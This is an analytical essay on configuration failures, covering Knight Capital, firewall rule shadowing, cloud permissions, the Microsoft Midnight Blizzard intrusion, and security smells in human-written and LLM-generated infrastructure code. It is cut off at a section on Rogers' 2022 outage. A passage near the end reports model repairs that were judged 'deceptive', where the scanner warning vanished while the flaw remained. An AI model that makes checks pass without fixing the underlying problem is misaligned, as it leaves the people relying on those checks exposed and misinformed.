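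Knight may have faced obstacles. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the field that held the flags had no free space left. Time was also short, since the SEC approved the exchange's program only in early July. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) reports criticism that the exchange launched the program all at once instead of starting with a few test stocks. However, Knight's rivals faced the same timetable and don't appear to have had similar trouble.

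The missed server was the easiest of the four to catch. A second person could have listed the software version on each of the eight servers and seen that one was different, without knowing anything about Power Peg.

A loss on this scale took more than two bad changes. Power Peg would have stopped at 500 shares if its counter had worked, and it wouldn't have started at all if Knight had used a new flag. A reviewer who looked only at the latest change would have missed the counter, which Knight had moved seven years earlier.

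### Three controls compared

Comparing the servers, deleting the dead code and limiting total orders would each have helped at a different time.

| Control | Before the July 2012 update | With one server missed | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing software on the eight servers | Probably finds no difference | Finds the missed server | Finds no difference |
| Deleting Power Peg in 2003 | Removes the hazard | Leaves nothing for the flag to activate | Leaves nothing for the flag to activate |
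| Limiting child orders to the size of the parent order | Has nothing to stop | Stops the excess orders | Stops the excess orders |

Comparing the servers takes little effort and would probably have prevented the loss on 1 August, but it detects only differences between them. Once the engineers had rolled back the seven updated servers, all eight ran the old code, so a drift report would have found nothing when the problem was at its worst. Even if the technician had updated every server, Knight could have triggered the same fault later by rolling back for an unrelated reason while flagged orders were still coming in.

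Deleting the dead code removes this hazard too, but it is hard to get people to do it while nothing is wrong. In 2012, Knight combined the deletion with the new feature, so undoing the feature also brought Power Peg back. A reader who commented on *Knightmare*, a widely shared blog post about the incident, suggested deleting Power Peg first, installing that version everywhere, verifying it, and only then installing the new feature. A rollback of the feature would then have left the servers on a version without Power Peg. This seems the best of the easy remedies, and it applies to any flag someone wants to reuse.

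The limit works even if nobody knows what is wrong. If a customer orders 500 shares, SMARS shouldn't buy 5,000, whatever the cause. Knight had checks against erroneous orders, but they came before SMARS. It also had a price cap, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check adds time to every order, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes SMARS as built for speed, with few checks of its own. A limit wouldn't have repaired the eighth server, but it would have kept the loss small and probably given Knight a clear reason to look for the fault.

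Knight had an earlier warning that it needed broader limits. In October 2011, it ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept generating prices from that data. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These steps made sense for that system, but Knight didn't consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system.

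### What the SEC established and what others added

The SEC's findings are good evidence for the sequence of changes, the figures and the missing controls, but weaker evidence for why people acted as they did. John Allspaw, an operations engineer, argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that nobody should treat the findings as a post-mortem, because a regulator's job is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules. He says they leave open why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had received such e-mails before and trusted them, and why a rollback seemed the right repair.

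Allspaw also objects to explaining an accident by what people should have done, because that doesn't explain what they did. He is right, but his objection applies less to the comparison of controls above. A list of software versions would have shown the server with old code whatever the technician believed. His point does matter for judging Knight's choices before the accident, when this was one of many checks it might have added and nobody knew which one it would need.

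Many popular accounts include details that the SEC didn't report. Dolfing (2019) calls Power Peg a test program that bought high and sold low. That idea may go back to August 2012, when International Business Times reported a theory from Nanex, a market-data firm, that Knight had accidentally released its test software. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes Power Peg as a tool for traders who wanted to keep an offer open at a fixed price. The SEC says only that Knight had once used Power Peg and that the program stopped when an order was filled.

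Knight survived the loss, although Seven (2014) writes in *Knightmare* that it "went bankrupt in 45-minutes". He also explains that the firm had about $365 million in cash the day before and raised $400 million from investors afterward. It merged with a competitor in 2013. Seven describes the new code as thoroughly tested, which the SEC doesn't say. The SEC's (2013) press release is also imprecise. It reports more than 4 million orders, whereas the settlement reports more than 4 million executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

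Seven's main lesson is that automated deployment would have prevented the loss. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a deployment that was already partly automated. In this version, an operations engineer ran a script to update every server, but one machine was down for maintenance, and the script skipped it and reported success. That would answer Allspaw's question about the technician's confidence, and Knight would have needed a check on the result more than it needed automation. But this account has ten servers instead of eight and has the script run on a single day, while the SEC describes an installation spread over several days, so it is too uncertain to settle whether automation would have prevented the loss.

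## Firewall rules and cloud permissions that are added and seldom removed

Knight kept Power Peg on its servers for nine years, probably because deleting it looked riskier than leaving it alone. Old firewall rules and access permissions stay in place for much the same reason.

A firewall decides which connections may pass between networks. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) describes how it does this with an ordered list of rules. Each rule names a source, a destination, details such as the port, and an action, either accept or deny. The firewall compares each packet of data with the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it applies a default, normally deny. Some firewalls instead check all the "deny" rules first, according to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* from NIST,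 the US standards institute.

Here is an invented list for a small company, without port numbers:

| Rule | Action | From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (new) | Allow | All office floors | Database | Some staff have moved to floor 4 |
| 2 | Deny | Contractors' desks on floor 2 | Database | Contractors shouldn't see customer data |
| 3 | Allow | Floors 1 to 3 | Database | Staff look up orders |
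| 4 | Allow | Supplier | Test server | The supplier maintains this server |
| 5 (new) | Allow | Test server | Database | Developers need realistic data |
| 6 | Deny | Anyone | Anywhere | Default |

Before this year, rule 2 blocked contractors and rule 3 let everyone else in. Then some staff moved to floor 4 and couldn't reach the database. An engineer allowed the whole building, to avoid the same problem after the next move, and put the new rule at the top, as rule 1, because a lot of traffic would match it. NIST recommends that placement for speed. But a contractor's connection now matches rule 1, so the firewall never checks rule 2. Al-Shaer and colleagues call this shadowing and class it as a critical error. It is hard to notice because anyone who looks for a rule about contractors will find one that forbids the connection.

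Rule 5 opens a path that no single rule allows. The supplier can already log in to the test server, and rule 5 lets that server connect to the database. So a supplier's employee, or a thief with that employee's password, can get to the customer data in two steps. The reviewer of rule 5 would have had to remember rule 4 to object.

Rule 3 now does nothing, since rule 1 already admits everyone rule 3 would, so an engineer might delete it. Suppose somebody later notices the contractors and narrows rule 1 to floor 4. This fixes the problem if rule 3 is still there, but otherwise everyone on floors 1 to 3 loses access to the database. A rule that is useless today can become necessary after another change, so the reluctance to delete old rules is at least partly justified.

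Splitting rules between two firewalls creates similar dependencies. NIST warns that the administrator of an inner firewall may rely on the outer one to block certain traffic, and that a colleague may later change the outer one.

Al-Shaer and colleagues measured how often people make such mistakes by asking 12 network administrators to write rules for a given policy. With a single firewall and about 40 rules, roughly 8% of the experts' rules had an anomaly such as shadowing or redundancy, compared with 13% for intermediate administrators and 27% for beginners. Not all of these anomalies were dangerous, since a redundant rule mostly just slows the firewall. But the administrators started from an empty list with the policy in front of them, which is much easier than extending a list that other people have been adding to for years.

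### Wool's studies of real rule sets

Companies treat their firewall rules as secret, so measurements of real ones are rare. The best-known measurements come from Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University, who cofounded AlgoSec, which sells firewall analysis software.

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 Check Point firewall rule sets, ranging from 5 to 2,671 rules. Wool didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so he counted violations of generally accepted guidelines. His 12 error types included letting any kind of service in from outside and managing the firewall over an unencrypted connection. Almost 80% of the firewalls had both of those errors, and nine of the 12 types appeared in more than half of them.

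Wool also examined whether more complicated firewalls had more errors. His measure of complexity adds the number of rules, the number of network objects (named machines or groups of machines that the rules refer to) and the number of possible paths between the firewall's network connections. A firewall with 144 rules, 968 objects and four connections has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 paths, so its complexity is 144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), Wool repeated the study with newer data, a second manufacturer and a revised measure that gives more weight to network connections.

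| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 Cisco PIX |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Error types | 12 | 36 |
| Complexity | rules + objects + paths | Check Point: rules × connections + objects; Cisco: lines in the file − 50 |
| Predicted errors | ln(complexity) + 1.5 | 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10 |
| Prediction at complexity 1,000 | 8.4 of 12 | 14 of 36 |
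| Prediction at complexity 10,000 | 10.7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |

Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. In the first, every firewall with three or fewer errors had a complexity below 100, although two others below 100 had six or more errors.

The logarithmic formulas don't show how the number of bad rules grows as a firewall grows. Wool counts each type of error once, whether one rule or ten rules cause it, so the count can't exceed 12 or 36 and has to level off. The formulas therefore don't contradict the earlier calculation, in which bad pairs grow with the square of the number of changes.

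The two studies also don't show that accumulated rules cause the errors. Neither recorded how old the rules were or how often anyone removed one, and a large company may have both a complicated network and a careless administrator. The most suggestive evidence comes from upgrades. Check Point's version 4.1 had safer defaults and a set-up wizard that could have prevented five of the 12 errors, yet the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool thinks the most likely reason is that customers who upgraded kept their old rules, which the new defaults didn't change.

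He advised keeping firewalls small and giving a new part of the network its own firewall instead of adding to the main one. This is sensible, but it moves some of the complexity into how the firewalls interact. When Al-Shaer's experts wrote rules for three firewalls, the share of rules with anomalies rose from 8% to 18%, though that exercise also had more than twice as many rules.

The firewalls in both studies are now obsolete, so Wool's percentages are out of date. The owners were companies that wanted an audit, and Wool warns that the sample may therefore lean towards badly configured firewalls. The correlation between complexity and errors is more likely to have lasted, since it held for two manufacturers and two sets of error definitions.

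### Recent figures on unused rules

The newest large-scale figures come from FireMon, which sells firewall management software. *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026) reports that 69% of rules are unused, 45% have no owner or documentation, and 17% are redundant or shadowed. The data come from 9.2 million policy checks, but FireMon doesn't say how many firewalls it included or how it chose them.

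In July 2025, FireMon had reported that 30% of rules were unused, 62.6% lacked an owner or documentation, and just over 10% were redundant or shadowed. The two releases are not good evidence of a trend, because companies are unlikely to have more than doubled their share of unused rules in eleven months while documenting the rest much better. A change in the customers or the method seems more plausible. FireMon says the 2025 figures describe firewalls before its product had cleaned them up, but it doesn't say in the 2026 release whether the same is true of the newer figures.

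A rule counts as unused if no traffic matched it during the measurement period, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine that largely repeats FireMon's case. That would include a rule for a backup site that the company hopes never to need. Still, even by the lower figure, nearly a third of the rules had no visible effect.

The same piece says the rules stay because nobody can be certain which ones are safe to remove. Some support for this comes from people with no firewall product to sell. *Astragalus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing network configurations, mentions that a cloud provider's growing data-centre networks keep unused legacy settings "to avoid unexpected incidents". The remark covers only one provider and gives no count, but it fits what the six-rule example suggests.

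### Why permissions stay in the cloud

In a cloud account, permissions determine which people and programs may read a storage bucket, start a server or change somebody else's permissions. Suppose a monthly sales report fails with an "access denied" error. An engineer gives the report program permission to read all the company's storage, because finding out which buckets it needs would take an hour. The report then runs, and because the extra access produces no error message, nobody has a reason to think about it again.

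Suppose another engineer wants to remove that access two years later. Nobody notices if the removal goes well, but if the program needs one of those buckets for the year-end accounts, the report fails in January and everyone knows whose change caused it. The access logs may not help much, because a permission that a program uses once a year looks unused for the other eleven months. Switching the permission off for a while before deleting it makes a mistake easier to undo, but doesn't prevent the failure.

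Engineers are rewarded quickly for granting access, but removing it is risky and nobody sees the benefit. Old permissions can therefore build up in an account even when every engineer acts reasonably. An operations agent, or anything else that later runs under that account, gets every permission the account has.

FireMon's percentages don't apply to cloud permissions. One cloud role can bundle hundreds of separate permissions, so the unused share depends heavily on whether one counts roles or permissions. The incentives are similar, but we can't infer the size of the surplus from them.

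### The test account that led to Microsoft's e-mail

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed an intrusion that shows how useful an old permission can be to an attacker. Microsoft (2024) attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group.

The group started in late November 2023 with a password spray, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an account in what Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) calls a "legacy, non-production test tenant". A tenant is a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own accounts. The compromised account didn't require multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone, so the password was enough to log in.

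A test account shouldn't lead to anything valuable. But the intruders used it to take over an old test application which, as iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reports from Microsoft's account, had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on data with permissions that a user has set. From there the intruders took three further steps:

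- They created more OAuth applications of their own.
- They created a user account in Microsoft's corporate environment and used it to consent to those applications.
- They used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

They then read e-mail from what Microsoft describes as a very small percentage of its corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders (TechTarget, *Microsoft*). Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, about six weeks after it began. Microsoft later said the group had also reached source code and internal systems (ITPro, *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*, 2024).

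As at Knight, the harm required a combination of faults. The test account's weak password and the test application's wide access would each have done little harm without the other. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped this entry. Removing the application's corporate access would arguably have mattered more, because it would also have protected the mailboxes from attackers who got into the test tenant another way.

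In its description, Microsoft doesn't say who gave the application its access, when, or why. The word "legacy" suggests that a test once needed the access and nobody removed it afterwards, but it may have been excessive from the start. Either way, drift detection would have missed the access if it was part of the declared configuration.

### Testing the whole configuration

*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns requests in ordinary language into firewall rules and checks both the individual rules and the full configuration. One check, the Safety Gate, rejects any individual rule that would let every source connect to every destination. Rule 1 and rule 5 in the example would pass this test, since both name a particular source and destination. After producing the full configuration, the pipeline simulates it with Batfish, a free network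 analysis tool.

Batfish builds a model of a network from the configuration files of its routers and firewalls. An engineer can state a property, such as "no contractor's desk can connect to the database", and the tool searches the model for a packet that would violate it. To do this, it groups packets that the rules treat in the same way and reasons about each group. Testing every packet separately would be impractical, because the addresses, ports and protocol number of an ordinary packet take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. In the example, the tool would find that rule 1 lets contractors connect to the database.

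Amazon Web Services applies automated reasoning to access policies in a similar way. Its software translates a policy into logical formulas, and a solver looks for any request that the policy would allow but a given security property forbids. The solver produces an example if one exists. Otherwise it proves that no request in the model violates the property, which no number of ordinary tests can do.

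The engineer still has to choose which property to test, and small differences in wording matter. If the company tests "the supplier can't connect to the database", the test passes because the rules block direct connections between the two. It misses the path through the test server, which consists of two separate connections that the rules allow. To find that path, the engineer has to ask whether any machine the supplier can log in to can reach the database.

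| Check | Finds that contractors can get in | Finds the supplier's path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each new rule alone | No | No |
| Comparing rules in pairs for overlaps | Yes, as a hidden "deny" rule | No |
| Testing "no contractor can connect to the database" | Yes | No |
| Testing "the supplier can't connect to the database" | No | No |
| Testing "no machine the supplier can log in to can connect to the database" | No | Yes |

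The Microsoft intrusion had a similar structure. The intruders used a test application to give other applications access to corporate mail. A search in November 2023 for test applications that had this access themselves might have missed the one they used. A useful check would have had to cover all the access an application could grant, as well as everything it could already read.

### Properties that nobody has written down

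If nobody specifies that the test server must not have access to customer data, no tool will report that it does. The solver's proof will be correct, but it will only cover the requirements that someone specified.

Some properties are general enough for a vendor to supply, such as "no storage is open to the public" or "nothing outside the company can use this role". Wool's lists of errors were properties of this kind, and they too couldn't account for what each machine was for. Wool couldn't tell which machines were web servers, so he counted web access as an error only when it reached more than 256 addresses, and a company could meet all 36 of his criteria while still exposing its payroll server.

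General properties are still useful because companies often omit basic restrictions. *Inside Job* (2025) found at least one network misconfiguration in 259 of 287 Kubernetes applications. The most common type was a lack of network policies, the rules that limit which parts of a cluster may connect to one another. Software can detect that a policy is missing, but someone who knows which parts need to communicate has to decide what it should contain.

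Batfish's model of the network can also be incomplete or out of date. If Batfish doesn't receive the configuration of a second firewall, or an engineer has changed the live configuration by hand, it analyzes a network that differs from the real one.

Finally, the properties themselves need maintenance, since people add exceptions when a check gets in the way of legitimate work. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies this in a neighbouring field, rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. It follows 2,355 rules whose maintainers had changed the matching conditions at least once, and finds that the suppression of false alarms "accumulates and persists". It is an open question whether the same happens to network properties, but the incentives look similar. In the example, the company might write down that only permanent staff and the test server may connect to the database. The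 nightly check would then keep passing long after the developers had finished their tests.

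## Security flaws in infrastructure code written by people and by language models

Infrastructure code keeps systems consistent, but it copies flaws as faithfully as everything else. Suppose a company has one Terraform template for databases, and thirty teams use it:

```hcl
# TODO: restrict access before launch
resource "aws_security_group" "orders_db" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
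    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine                 = "postgres"
  instance_class         = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage      = 20
  username               = "shop"
  password               = "Winter2019"
  publicly_accessible    = true
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.orders_db.id]
}
```

*IntelliSA* (2026), which presents a scanner for infrastructure code, describes security smells as recurring patterns that hint at a weakness without showing how anyone could exploit it. This template has at least three:

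- The file contains the database password, so anyone who can read the file can log in. Deleting the line doesn't help much, because the version history keeps the old copy. All thirty databases also share the password.
- The address range 0.0.0.0/0 covers the whole internet. Since the database is also publicly accessible, anyone can try to log in.
- The comment at the top has no effect on the database, but it tells an attacker that the restriction is missing. It also suggests that somebody meant to add one and forgot.

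Drift detection finds nothing wrong here, because all thirty databases match the template. If one team narrows the address range by hand, the next apply opens the database again. Correcting the template doesn't help a team until that team applies the new version.

One bad value can also spread within a single project. *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* (2022) presents TaintPup, a tool that traces such values through Puppet code and lists the resources that receive them.

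### Smells in human-written code

The best-known count comes from *The Seven Sins*, in which Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) examined 1,726 Puppet scripts and identified seven security smells: hard-coded secrets, empty passwords, administrator rights by default, servers that accept connections from any address, web connections without encryption, weak cryptography, and comments that mention an unfixed problem. They then built a scanner called SLIC and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. It reported 21,201 smells, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. The smells had a median lifetime of 20 months, and one hard-coded secret lasted 98 months.

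They also reported 1,000 randomly chosen smells to the developers. They received 212 responses, and the developers agreed to fix 148 of the smells.

*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) repeated the work for two other configuration tools. A new scanner reported 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. Four smells occurred in all three languages: hard-coded secrets, suspicious comments, unrestricted addresses and unencrypted web connections. Rahman and Williams (2021), in *A Different Kind of Smell*, add up the counts from the two studies and get 67,801 smells and 9,175 hard-coded passwords. *GLITCH* (2022) combined the lists from these studies into nine smells and built one scanner for several languages.

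Infrastructure code has other defects besides security smells. The "Gang of Eight" taxonomy sorts defects of all kinds into eight categories. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) manually analysed 6,612 code changes and found that these categories also apply to newer tools, including Terraform and AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK).

### How many of the warnings are right

All these totals depend on the scanners' accuracy. Precision is the share of a scanner's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems it finds. According to *The Seven Sins* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of the original paper, 28 graduate students checked 140 scripts by hand, and the SLIC scanner scored 0.99 on both measures.

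Reis, Abreu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter*, got a very different result. They ran SLIC on 34,574 scripts from 1,419 repositories, which produced 31,990 warnings. Two of the researchers then checked 502 of these. In a sample with the same mix of types as the full set, 64% of the warnings were correct. In a second sample, with 36 warnings of each type, the figure was 55%:

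| Smell | Example | Share of all warnings | Correct, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | A password in the file | 69.9% | 26 |
| Web connection without encryption | An address starting with http:// | 11.7% | 10 |
| Suspicious comment | A link to a bug report | 8.7% | 8 |
| Weak cryptography | A password hashed with MD5 | 4.7% | 25 |
| Server open to any address | 0.0.0.0 | 2.4% | 28 |
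| Empty password | "" | 2.1% | 21 |
| Administrator by default | A user called "admin" | 0.5% | 21 |

The researchers opened 228 issues, got responses from project owners to 51 and could use 33 of them. By the owners' judgement, SLIC's precision was lower, at 28%.

Many of the errors came from matching text without its context. SLIC flagged the variable `md5checksum` as weak cryptography, although it only held a file's checksum. It also counted a username on its own as a secret, which the practitioners didn't accept.

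If 28% of the original study's 21,201 smells were real, the total would be about 5,900. At 64% it would be about 13,600. The owners know their systems best, but very few answered, and an owner may reject a correct warning because fixing it is a nuisance. Responses in the original study are much closer to 64% than to 99%, since developers agreed to fix 70% of the smells they responded to. The finding that hard-coded passwords are common still holds, because even 28% of 1,326 is about 370. The median lifetime of 20 months is more doubtful, because false warnings can stay in the code for years when nobody has a reason to fix them.

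Reis and colleagues used practitioners' feedback to revise SLIC's seven rules and add three more. In a study with 131 practitioners, the new scanner eventually reached 83% precision. They measured only precision, so it is unclear how many real flaws the scanner misses.

### Testing generated Terraform

NSync's patches copied settings that already existed in the cloud, but a model that writes new infrastructure from a request has to choose the settings itself. Suppose someone asks for a private storage bucket that keeps old versions of its files. The code parses if Terraform can read it, deploys if AWS accepts it, and does what was asked if the bucket is private and keeps old versions. Code that passes all three tests can still have a security weakness that the request didn't mention, such as missing encryption.

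IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark of 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, mainly tests whether generated code does what the user asked. According to *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), it compares the resources in the code, and the dependencies between them, with a specification of what the user wanted. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt at 19.36% of the requests, compared with 86.6% of Python tasks.

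That result is now mostly of historical interest, and the benchmark was itself flawed. *IaC Generation with LLMs* reports that only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions completed a Terraform plan. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* updates the benchmark's requests to work with current versions of Terraform and records parsing, planning and specification failures separately. Most of this research covers Terraform on AWS, though *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) provides tasks for CDK, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language.

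Models can often fix parsing errors by trying again. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) presents IaCGen, which returns error messages to the model until the code works. With Claude 3.5, IaCGen produced valid syntax for 79.7% of IaC-Eval's requests on the first attempt and for all of them within seven attempts. Repeated feedback did much less for security on DPIaC-Eval, the same project's benchmark for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure language. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) reports that only 8.4% of the results on that benchmark met the security requirements after several rounds.

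Vargas and colleagues tested security more directly, using seven models and 17 IaC-Eval requests for storage, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. Some prompts didn't mention security, some gave general advice such as encrypting data, and the most detailed ones listed the exact checks that two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, would apply. They tried each kind of prompt with and without an example of secure code. Each model made five attempts at every version of each request, producing 510 files. A file passed Checkov only if it triggered no warnings, but it could pass Trivy with low-severity ones.

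The scanner results below are for the most detailed prompts:

| Model | Parses | Plans, if it parses | Passes Checkov | Passes Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 82.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 93.9% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
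| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 75.9% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

WizardCoder's code parsed almost as often as Claude's but was almost never secure. WizardCoder also scored only 8.93% on IaC-Eval, so even when code parses, it often doesn't do what the user asked. That score, however, comes from IaC-Eval's full set of requests, which was much larger.

When the prompts didn't mention security, even the three strongest models almost never passed Trivy. Claude passed 4 times out of 134, Gemini 5 out of 106 and GPT-5.4 2 out of 141. Claude's 92.5% therefore shows that it can follow detailed security instructions, but someone has to write them. Putting a company's own list of checks into every prompt would probably help, although more detail didn't always improve the results. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy 51 times with general advice and only 24 times with the detailed list, because it added encrypted logging whose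 dependencies Trivy couldn't resolve.

The low Checkov scores are less alarming than they look. The two most common failures were storage buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in a second region, and many safe buckets lack both. Many of the planning failures were also minor. In 346 of 413 cases, the code declared a variable without giving it a value, which an engineer could often supply in a minute.

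### Comparing generated code with human code

Human-written code also triggers many warnings, so a high number of warnings in generated code doesn't show that models are worse than engineers. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 generated files and 634 human-written ones. The generated files came from 12 configurations of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three configurations and GPT-5 in two, with different prompts or reasoning settings.

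Shaw divided the number of warnings by the number of resources in each file. Small files had more warnings per resource, so he compared files of similar size. All 12 configurations had between 3.2 and 3.9 times the human rate. The gap was widest for files with a single resource (4.9 times) and narrowest for files with twenty or more (1.4 times, a difference that wasn't statistically significant).

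The comparison isn't fair, as Shaw largely acknowledges. The people and the models didn't do the same tasks, and many of the human files were curated examples instead of production code. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login, so a model that followed the instruction triggered a warning. Without those prompts, the range was still 2.4 to 3.9 times the human rate, which suggests that the prompts don't explain the whole gap.

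The study's resource counts are also a problem. It found an average of only 0.9 resources per generated CloudFormation file and 1.15 per Kubernetes file, which Shaw says is too low. Together these formats make up a fifth of the generated files. Undercounting raises the number of warnings per resource, and it probably also put some larger files in the single-resource group, where the gap looked widest.

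The counts for Terraform are more reliable. Generated Terraform files had 4.6 warnings per resource, compared with 2.75 for human-written files. But the generated files were about ten times larger on average, and larger files normally have fewer warnings per resource, so the gap between files of equal size could be wider.

Code written by models probably triggers more security warnings than code written by people, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many more. A better test would give engineers and models the same requests, without mentioning security, and have reviewers check which warnings identified real flaws.

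Shaw's comparison of reasoning modes is more reliable because it uses the same model and prompts. On simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13% fewer warnings per resource with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Just telling it to reason step by step made no measurable difference.

### Sending the warnings back

Vargas and colleagues tried one round of running a scanner, sending its warnings to the model and asking for a corrected file. Among files that parsed, GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, and WizardCoder's from 0.5% to 42.1%. Claude's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%.

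WizardCoder's 42% result on Trivy after feedback covers only the 171 files that parsed. In the first round, 397 files had parsed, and all of them needed revision because they failed Checkov. If the other 226 no longer parsed after revision, the repairs broke more than half of the files, and only 72 of the original 397 (18%) ended up both readable and clean on Trivy. That is still an improvement on 0.5%, but a much smaller one than 42% suggests.

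Repairs can also remove existing protection. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write code for IaC-Eval's requests and revise it up to five times. The prompts already asked for code that followed a published security standard. Over 5,968 runs, the average share of Checkov's checks that passed rose from 73% to about 83%. In 13.8% of runs, however, at least one revision failed a check that the previous version had passed.

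On a stricter count, the figure is 3.3%. The two counts differ because one check can apply to several resources. Suppose a file has two encrypted buckets and a repair leaves one unencrypted. The 13.8% figure includes that case, but the strict count leaves it out because the check still passes for the other bucket.

Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure and call most of the extra cases in the looser count measurement artefacts. Some certainly are, since the looser count includes files that had one secure bucket and one insecure bucket from the start. But in their own two-bucket example, a bucket really does lose its encryption, so the true rate is probably between the two figures.

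Most losses happened when the model reorganised the file instead of editing the faulty line. On the looser count, the model added, removed or replaced whole resources in 79% of the repairs that lost a check. These repairs changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the rest. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later, usually in the next round.

Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds. The average pass rate was 83.1% after the third round, 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. These differences are tiny, and different files remained at each stage, so the evidence for exactly three is weak. Agyekum and Santos also propose, but haven't tested, locking the settings that already pass and telling the model when it has broken a check. These ideas seem more promising.

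Even a single targeted repair can have side effects. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) asked three models to fix one Checkov warning at a time and leave unrelated resources alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the warning in 80 of 96 attempts. Only 10 of the resulting files were free of all warnings, but that is a poor measure of the repairs because the prompt told the model to fix only one problem. In files with a deliberately inserted flaw, reviewers judged 23 repairs to be sound, but 10 of those introduced a new warning. Some new warnings may be harmless. For example, a repair that adds a bucket for logs gives Checkov one more bucket to check.

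Alsaid and colleagues also claim that 10 of the 14 repairs they reviewed in real-world files (71%) were "deceptive", meaning that the warning disappeared but the danger remained. Nine of those 10 involve a single Checkov rule. They describe this rule as forbidding permissions that cover every resource, but Vargas and colleagues describe it as requiring logs of network traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, leftover permissions don't show that a repair failed. The percentage therefore deserves little weight, although the problem is plausible. In the database template, for example, deleting the comment would remove one of the warnings and leave the database just as exposed.

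Feedback also can't fix flaws that the scanner misses. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured how well scanners detect flaws in ordinary programs. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged only about 5%. On another, the scanners flagged at least three quarters of the programs, whether they were secure or not. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, finds that studies overestimate security by 7 to 21 times when they measure it only with a scanner.

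Scanners may do better on infrastructure code, where many flaws are visible in a single setting. But their general rules, like Wool's for firewalls, can't account for each machine's purpose.

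## Rogers, 2022: a risk score that fell with each successful step

Rogers Communications, a Canadian telephone and internet company, used an algorithm to rate the risk of its network changes, based partly on how well earlier changes had gone. On 8 July 2022, Rogers made a change that the algorithm had rated "Low". Within minutes the company's whole network stopped working, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted about 26 hours, although most customers were back online a little sooner.

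The main account of the 2022 outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's report for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. It relies mostly on Rogers' answers, and the public version has many technical passages blacked out. Rogers gave the consultants a full root-cause analysis of its April 2021 outage, but not of the 2022 one.

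### How one deletion stopped the network

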